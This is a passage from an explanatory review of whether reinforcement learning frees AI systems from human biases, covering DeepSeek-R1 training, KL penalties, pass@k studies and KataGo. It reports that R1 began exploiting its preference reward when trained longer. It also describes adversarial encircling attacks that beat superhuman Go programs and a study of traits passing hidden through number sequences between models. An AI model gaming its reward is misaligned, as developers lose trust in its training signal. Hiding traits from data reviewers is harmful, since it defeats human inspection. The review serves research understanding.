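| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

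The mathematics and science results give some support to the idea that human-like examples hold a model back. After its first round of reinforcement learning, R1 was behind R1-Zero on all three tests, and it never caught up on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. But in programming, R1 was ahead from the start and increased its lead. If human reasoning patterns were a general handicap, they should have hurt R1's programming too.

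The comparison has other weaknesses. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 77.9 and 74.0 is about one problem. R1's training included a reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance a little. Guo and colleagues attribute the low mathematics scores after the first stage to the small number of examples. The tests measure how often each model finds the right answer, not anchoring, framing or any other cognitive bias, so they do not test the claim that human examples introduce such biases.

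#### Mixed languages and less human reasoning

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. The base model had learned mainly from these two languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward however the reasoning was worded, so nothing discouraged the mixture.

Because people found the result hard to read, Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward when they trained R1. This reward equals the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. They report that it caused a "slight degradation" in performance, but they kept it for readability.

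GRPO can turn this small reward for style into a strong training signal on questions the model has already mastered. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct and correctly formatted, but 8 are entirely in English and 8 are only 60% in English. Without the language reward, all the advantages are zero. With it, the totals are 3 and 2.6, the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Right and wrong answers get the same advantages in a group where half are correct.

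The small loss of performance suggests that mixing languages helped the model somewhat, or at least that preventing it did some harm. But both languages are human, and a person who thinks in two languages can be biased in both. To find out whether a model is anchored, we have to change an irrelevant number in the question and see whether the answer changes. A model that estimates 40 when the number is 10 and 60 when it is 100 is anchored, while one that gives the same estimate both times is not, however strange or ordinary its reasoning looks.

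The best-known example of R1-Zero's new behaviour also looks quite human. Partway through training, the model began to use the word "wait" much more often when it went back over its work. In one solution it interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait." and began rechecking its steps. Guo and colleagues describe the tone as anthropomorphic. Reinforcement learning made the model check itself more often, but it did so in words a person might use on noticing a mistake.

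#### Where no mechanical check exists

R1 also had to handle requests, such as writing tasks, whose answers no program can check. For helpfulness, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which answer in each pair was better. To protect the results from the judge's biases, they asked it about each pair four times, with the answers in random order, because its verdict could depend on which came first. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the data, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

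R1's developers used this preference reward only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit it when training went on longer. R1's training on open-ended questions was therefore short and relied on a judge that had learned from human text. Many questions on which people show cognitive biases are open-ended, such as how much to pay for something or which risk to take.

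### What each system takes from people

R1-Zero's training wasn't strictly self-play, because people supplied the questions and there was no opponent. A language model could come closer by writing its own problems and solving them, with a program to check the answers. The problems could then get harder as the model improved, just as AlphaGo Zero's opponent got stronger. But if the model starts from pretraining, human text still influences which problems it writes, and it is limited to problems whose answers a program can check.

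| System | What it takes from people at the start | Main source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go | Result of the game |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 formal proofs | Formal proof checker |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model trained on human text, and questions with known answers | Correct answers and passed tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus examples of human-like reasoning | The same, plus language consistency and preference rewards |
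| Ineffable Intelligence's planned system | No human data, according to its investors | Consequences of its actions in built environments |

### Whether machine proofs contain new methods

A language model or a related system could most plausibly go beyond human methods in mathematics, because a formal checker can verify every step. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems "in a manner quite different to human mathematicians". They cite DeepMind's own announcement, where Silver is among the people credited, so this is not an independent judgement.

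The checker accepts any proof whose steps are valid, whether the proof contains a new idea or combines familiar ones, so passing it doesn't show that a proof is novel. Mathematicians have to judge that by comparing the proof with the methods they already know. Olympiad problems are also a poor test of novelty, because the organisers choose problems that students can solve with known techniques. A proof can look unfamiliar just because it takes hundreds of small steps where a person would take one large one.

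A new proof method would be good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond the human proofs it began with, but much weaker evidence about bias in other kinds of judgement. A system that has found a new way to prove an inequality may still give a higher salary estimate after reading a large, irrelevant number, because nothing in its training on proofs penalised that.

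## The case that the human starting point persists through reinforcement learning

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but almost every language model learns from human text before it gets reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master learned in a similar order, imitating human games before it began self-play. Master may therefore be a better comparison for language models than Zero. If so, a language model could keep much of what it learned from people, however long the later training lasts.

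### What AlphaGo Master shows about a human start

Master's results rule out one version of this objection, that a human start keeps a system near human level. Silver and colleagues report that Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so Master's chance was probably higher than 95%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. Master later lost to AlphaGo Zero, but that doesn't show it was near human level.

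Master may still have kept human preferences that didn't weaken its play. It abandoned at least one convention by invading corners at the 3-3 point early in the game, which players had learned to avoid. We don't know how many others it kept, because we have no figure for how often its moves matched those of human players.

Master also had ways to move away from its starting point that most language models lack. Its network learned from a search at every move, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero got one reward for each whole answer. Exploration noise could lead Master to try moves to which its network gave very low probability, while language models usually explore only by sampling answers from their own probabilities.

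### What a penalty for leaving the starting model does

Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the mathematics shows exactly how such a penalty preserves the model's preferences. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give a general form of the objective. For one question, training looks for the probabilities π(*y*) of the possible answers *y* that maximise

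Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for an answer and π_ref(*y*) is its probability under the starting model. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets how much it counts. (Wu and colleagues write this weight as 1/β, so a large β in their formula means a weak penalty.)

The best possible distribution is

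π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting that into the objective turns it into

β log *Z* − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other distribution can do better.

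Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. The formula then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 148 for β = 0.2:

| Chance of a correct answer at the start | Optimum with β = 0.5 | Optimum with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 60% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% |

With the weaker penalty, a model that is right one time in ten becomes right almost every time. But a correct answer that starts with a one-in-a-million chance still almost never appears, even after becoming 148 times more likely.

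Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a problem by a textbook method 9% of the time and by an unusual method 1% of the time, and both give the right answer. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy uses the textbook method about 85% of the time and the unusual one about 9%, so the textbook method is still nine times as likely. The same applies to a bias that doesn't affect the reward. If anchored and unanchored estimates get the same reward, the optimal policy produces them in their original proportion.

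In practice the penalty is often much weaker than in these examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a weight of 0.001, which would multiply the odds by a number with more than 400 digits. At the optimum, even the one-in-a-million answer would be practically certain.

Developers can also loosen the penalty by replacing the reference model during training. Suppose β = 0.2 and training reaches the optimum. If the developers then measure the penalty from the new model, a second round would multiply the odds by 148 again. The probability of the one-in-a-million answer would rise to about 2% after two rounds and 77% after three.

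Some recent methods have no penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, left it out of their training experiments to avoid constraining the model, citing DAPO and Oat-Zero as precedents. The starting model still influences the result without the limit in the formula. Without a penalty, all distributions that contain only correct answers are equally good, because they earn the same reward. A model can always use the textbook method or always use an unusual one, and the starting probabilities and chance decide which of these training produces.

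Reinforcement learning may even strengthen the starting preference. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): the model samples some correct answers more often than others, so training reinforces those answers more often and makes them even more likely. AlphaZero's strong preferences between equally good replies in the Ruy Lopez may have built up in a similar way.

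### Answers the model never samples

The formula describes an optimum, but training has to find it by trying answers, and an answer that the model never writes can't earn a reward. If an answer has probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 16 answers per group, a one-in-a-million answer appears in about one of every 62,500 groups. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in its whole training run, spread over many different questions, so it would almost certainly never have produced such an answer to a given question.

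Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. So no answer is strictly impossible, but one with a probability far below 1/*n* is out of reach in practice.

An update based on a few samples can lower the probability of correct answers that weren't sampled, so *BroRL* (2025) samples much larger groups of answers. In a simulation, larger groups eliminated these losses. But a group would still need about a million answers before a one-in-a-million answer became likely to appear in it.

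A correct answer can also become more likely without the model ever sampling it, because the same network answers every question. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this in terms of solution length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, its chance of a complete solution is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model then practises on shorter problems that use the same steps and becomes 90% reliable at each step, its chance on the long problem rises to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This works only if some other question rewards the missing skill.

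### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning lets a model reach answers that were practically out of reach before. Most measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* for a large *k* measures the share of problems the model can solve at all.

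Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

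Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and a Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, and also ran tests on programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

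With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the result. Results were similar for programming problems, which are even harder to get right by guessing because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

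Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On a 2024 competition, a base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. They also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was more likely to give, but they checked only two problems.

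The penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't seem to cause the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 became much lower, so in this experiment the penalty didn't preserve the range of problems the base model can solve. Increasing samples per question from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better in the end.

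#### Longer training

One reply, made in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), is that these models had not trained for long enough. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. The method keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model. It started from a small model that had already learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, so the starting model was not strictly a base model.

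Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight authors, later tested two versions of the resulting model. They counted a problem as solved if at least one answer passed the check, and allowed thousands of attempts for most problems. For the second version, the 3,404 problems divided as follows:

| | Solved after ProRL | Not solved after ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the starting model | 2,388 | 175 |
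| Not solved by the starting model | 48 | 793 |

ProRL solved some problems that the starting model had failed, but it failed more than three times as many that the starting model had solved. When correct answers to a problem are very rare, whether it counts as solved can depend on chance. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The ratio does make the gains look smaller than they were, because the starting model had solved 2,563 problems and left only 841 unsolved. ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had not. It could solve fewer problems overall, but its gains were not negligible.

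The training mainly improved reliability. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but within 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved more, 40% compared with 30%.

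Differences in answer format may also have exaggerated earlier gains. Wu and colleagues noticed that the starting model often wrote answers in a form that the checking program didn't accept, such as a fraction in a different notation. ProRL had trained on this collection of tasks and usually followed the expected format. Before comparing the models, Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and converted equivalent answers to the same form.

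#### What the falling scores leave out

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@*k* often falls, but argue that this doesn't show the model has gained no new abilities. If one of eight answers to a question is correct, the model's success rate on that question is probably about 1 in 8. At that rate, at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed, so further training on the question can't improve pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied, which may leave it unable to solve other problems.

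They tested this on a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, its accuracy on two difficult sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

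A model can learn from a group with no correct answers in the form of training that Chen and colleagues describe. Each wrong answer receives a reward of −1, so training can make failed attempts less likely and leave more probability for everything else. By contrast, the group comparison in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would give every answer in such a group an advantage of zero.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the damage occurs in problems the base model solves only occasionally. It proposes a method to protect performance on these problems, but does not claim that the method finds solutions the base model lacked.

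The narrowing doesn't always happen, either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta also planted errors in worked solutions and trained simple probes to detect those errors from the model's internal activity. The probes did about equally well at every stage, so the model apparently didn't get better at representing mistakes.

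Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model had the knowledge from the start. This is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems that the model could already solve, but it doesn't explain the increase. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points, so the experiment may be weak evidence about training that changes a model much more.

### New combinations of old skills

It is hard to know what a real model learned in pretraining, so some researchers design artificial tasks in which they control the skills a model starts with.

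Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model simple functions that change a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including some with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

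The rewarded problems had to require combining functions. Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that the pessimistic pass@*k* results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well, where little is left to discover. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same kind of string task and also found that reinforcement learning substantially improved performance across combinations of different lengths.

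Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b", which let them check every step of its work. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have taken more than 256 tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts that combined several rules into one step. Its pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

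With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. Early in this training, it mostly got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts that merged consecutive steps became common later, and became more common than single steps after roughly 12,500 rounds.

The result also held for an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits. After training, 16 attempts were enough for it to find valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

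Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reach a less optimistic conclusion. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model first imitated worked solutions that reasoned forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or a mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning on longer problems followed:

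| Method in the worked solutions | Accuracy on short problems after imitation | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model shown examples of both methods learned which one suited each type of problem. The models shown examples of only one became better at using it where it worked well, but never discovered the other, even though using it would have earned more reward. Their starting point clearly persisted through reinforcement learning.

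The two findings are compatible. Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts consist of rules the model already knew, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues count getting better at combining steps as improving an existing strategy. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call new. The experiments also used artificial tasks and fairly small models, so they can't show how often much larger models discover new methods.

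### What this means for biases

Removing a bias may be easier than adding a missing ability. Human writing contains unbiased judgements as well as biased ones, and textbooks that explain anchoring and how to avoid it. A model trained on this writing will probably give an unanchored estimate at least some of the time. If 10% of its estimates are unanchored and only those earn a reward, the optimal policy with β = 0.2 gives unanchored estimates 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning could then remove most of the bias even if Yue and colleagues are right that it only makes existing reasoning more likely.

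Whether a bias survives therefore depends less on the model's ability to discover new reasoning than on whether the reward distinguishes biased answers from unbiased ones. This argument assumes that the model learned the bias from human text, which only experiments can establish.

### How human influence passes through generated text

Training a language model on text it generated doesn't by itself remove human influence, because the model learned from people. The self-play data for AlphaGo's value network also carried human influence, since a network trained to imitate human players chose the opening moves.

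A filter reduces bias only if it rejects biased text more often than unbiased text. Suppose 60% of a model's estimates are anchored, and developers train the next model on only those with correct spelling. If anchored answers are spelled as well as the others, 60% of the kept answers are still anchored. A filter that removes three quarters of the anchored answers and none of the others would reduce the anchored share to 27%, and to about 9% if the developers repeated the process with the next model. But if a judge with the same bias keeps anchored answers twice as often as others, the anchored share rises to 75%.

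Selecting for correct answers can still preserve unwanted habits. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model writes many solutions and then learns to imitate the successful ones, including any invalid steps they contain. Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures and so discourages steps that are more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. Neither method discourages a habit that is equally common in failed and successful solutions.

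Generated text can also pass on abilities. Yue and colleagues examined distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed, unlike the models they tested after reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore take a model beyond its own starting point, but the new patterns come from a teacher model that also began with human text.

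Some traits may pass through text that doesn't mention them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on these sequences, so a developer who read the training data would have found only numbers. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes took on the trait and might say, when asked its favourite animal, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller Qwen model.

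Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model, so it doesn't mean that traits spread easily between unrelated models. But developers often meet this condition when they train a new version of a model on text from an earlier version, and checking the content of that text may not be enough to keep traits from passing on.

The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones. If that is right, the risk may be much smaller when developers train all of a model's weights.

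The obsession with cats was also a trait that the researchers deliberately gave the teacher model, and their result doesn't show that a bias such as anchoring could pass through a list of numbers. But human biases have a more direct route. The text that models write for training usually consists of explanations, estimates and advice, where a biased judgement can appear openly and the next model can imitate it.

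## The case that self-taught systems acquire errors of their own

A system that has never seen human data can still make systematic errors, because its training covers some situations thoroughly and others hardly at all, and its computation is limited. On this view, removing human data changes which errors a system makes. The best-studied example is in Go, where KataGo, a self-taught program far stronger than any human player, has a weakness that amateurs don't share.

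### The encircling attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker, a program trained only to beat KataGo. The attacker learned much as KataGo did, but it played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it started from random weights, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

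The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which lost the game under Tromp-Taylor scoring. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a weakness in how KataGo judges positions. The new attacker lets KataGo form a connected ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

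More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. Still, KataGo lost most of its games at a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

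A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, yet the attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The attacker was at a disadvantage in that match because it predicted Wang's replies with KataGo's network, but other amateurs beat it online too. Elo ratings can't represent these results because they treat strength as a single number, and here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost anyone beats the attacker.

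People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The team's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), describes the strategy as simple enough to teach.

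Other self-taught programs share the weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an attacker that loses to novices should win almost no games against either program. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. In Scientific American, David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

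### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. A network from May 2023 won all 50 of its games against the original attacker with only 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

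Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions, and two further defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program by self-play with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points of the board can exchange information directly. They then trained new attackers against each program:

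| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encircling | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Encircling | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Encircling, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Encircling, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
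| Defender after nine rounds | Encircling, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Encircling | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. This weakness is new and doesn't involve a ring.

The defences had some effect. The separate attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched more, and *Beyond the Board*, the team's account of the later work, reports that new attacks took more computation to find. But the defenders seem to have learned particular arrangements rather than the general principle, since what they learned did not carry over to small changes. The new encircling attacks differ in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people find all of them about equally easy to handle.

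Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The obstacle is the computation needed to find the attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times the amount needed to defend against them.

KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they analyze games much better and misread complicated fights less often. They may still have the weakness, since the older networks had it despite being superhuman on average. A proper test would require training an attacker against the new networks.

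### Why the programs misjudge the ring

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu suggests that KataGo's network counts liberties in a way that fails on groups that form a ring. The network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, and a count has to move along the group from stone to stone. In a chain with two ends, adding the counts that arrive at a stone from either side gives the correct total. In a ring, the counts can go all the way round and include the same liberties again. A ring with 8 liberties could then appear to have 16 and seem to need no defence.

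Wu is over 70% confident in the general explanation. As evidence, he notes that editing the position to break the ring makes the misjudgement disappear, even when the group inside stays surrounded.

He also estimates that large rings of this kind occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to correct the mistake. Even if the mistake turned a certain win into a loss in one game in a thousand, KataGo's win rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.7 Elo points between equal players. A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it has already counted, which would use some of the network's capacity.

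The account combines two possible causes, the type of network and the shortage of examples. Tseng and colleagues tested the type of network with their vision transformer, which lost 78% of its games against a retrained attacker. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, though a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid the problem. They think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program whose only opponent has the same strength and reasoning may never explore certain situations.

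Evidence from networks that never used self-play complicates this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other was a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker then played 720 games against each, starting from positions that already contained a ring. It won 70.4% of its games against the convolutional network but only 23.9% against the hybrid.

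Self-play doesn't seem necessary for the weakness, since the network behind the first figure had learned only from people and still had it. A shortage of examples could explain both cases, because large rings are rare in human games too. The second figure need not contradict Tseng and colleagues, because the hybrid faced an attacker that had not trained against it. Their vision transformer also did well in that situation, losing only 2.5% of its games to the original attacker. A network's design may therefore affect how easily an existing attack succeeds, but a new attacker can still find a version that works.

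KataGo's weakness shows that a system trained without human examples can make an error that people avoid. It doesn't show that human game records would have prevented the error. People avoid it because they can trace a ring-shaped group once around and count each liberty once, not because they have seen more such groups. A record of their moves doesn't include that counting method.

### The hot stove effect

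A learner can also make a situation rare through its own choices. For example, a learner that drops an option after one bad result never finds out whether the result was bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

Suppose one option always pays 0 and another pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that both are worth 0 on average. A learner tries the uncertain option, estimates its value by the average result so far, and gives it up as soon as that average falls below 0. Half of all learners lose on the first trial and stop at once with an estimate of −1. The others continue, and many of them stop later:

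| Trial after which the learner stops | Share of all learners | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.33 |
| 5 | 6.3% | −0.20 |
| 7 | 3.9% | −0.14 |

About 92% of learners have given up on the option after 100 trials, and all of them eventually do. Their final estimates average 1 − π/2, or about −0.57, for an option worth 0. The errors don't cancel because learners who overrate the option keep trying it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stop.

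In this example the mistake costs nothing, because the sure option is equally good. Now suppose that the uncertain option pays +1 with a chance of 60%, which makes it worth 0.2 per trial. If *h* is the chance that a learner ever gives it up, then

*h* = 0.4 + 0.6*h*²

The first term is the chance of losing the first trial. After a win, the learner's total must fall two steps, each with chance *h*, which gives the second term. The solution is *h* = 2/3, so two thirds of learners eventually abandon the better option.

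Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that sample an option less often when it seems inferior, without abandoning it completely. In the original example, with equal chances of winning and losing, suppose a learner takes ten more trials after a first win but only one more after a first loss. Its average estimate is then 1/11 after a first win and −1/2 after a first loss, or about −0.2 overall.

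Denrell and March offer the effect as an explanation for behaviour that people usually put down to risk aversion or unwillingness to change. A self-taught system could therefore look as cautious as a person without having learned caution from anyone.

An extension of Denrell and March's argument could explain why KataGo overrates its ring, even though learners normally discover their overestimates. In self-play, the same network plays both sides. If it overrates the ring, it underrates the attack on the ring, so the side that could expose the mistake has no reason to attack. No one has measured this effect in KataGo, but training records showing that attacks on rings became rarer as the program learned would support the explanation.

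Exploration reduces the effect, because AlphaGo Zero's noise and search bonus lead it to try moves it would otherwise neglect. But they work on one move at a time. The encircling attack takes many moves that make sense only together, so a single random move toward it would probably just look like a mistake.

Reinforcement learning on a language model resembles Denrell's second case. If an unusual method fails in the few answers that use it, training makes the method less likely, and later groups of answers provide fewer tests of it. The average update still favours methods that work, so the risk comes from small samples rather than a consistent bias towards worse methods.

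### Biases that limited computation can produce

Some errors would remain even if a learner had explored everything, because avoiding them would take more time and computation than the improvement is worth. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which compares human behaviour with the best use of limited time and computation instead of with perfect reasoning.

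Anchoring can arise even when a learner makes the best use of its time. Suppose the right answer to a question is 150 and a learner starts from an irrelevant number, 250. Each step of thought removes 20% of the remaining error but takes time that the learner counts as equal to an error of 2. Another step is worthwhile only while the error is above 10, so the learner stops after 11 steps, at about 159. A learner that starts from 50 stops at about 141. Their answers differ by about 17 only because they started from different numbers. If each step took half as long, the difference would shrink to about 9.

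AlphaZero's search is similar in some ways, since it stops after a fixed number of simulations and its result is weighted towards the network's priors.

Marcel Binz and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks that learn how to make decisions from scratch. Networks with limited complexity developed shortcuts that psychologists had already described in people, such as deciding on the basis of a single reason, the way someone might choose a flat by the rent alone. Because the networks learned from scratch, these shortcuts can't have come from human examples.

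These results make it plausible that some human-like biases would return in a self-taught system, but which ones depends on which resources are scarce for that system. People have little working memory and think slowly, while a Go program can run thousands of simulations for each move. KataGo's apparent method of counting liberties also looks like a sensible shortcut, because it is simple and correct in more than 99.9% of games, but human players don't use it.

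### Errors from predicting text

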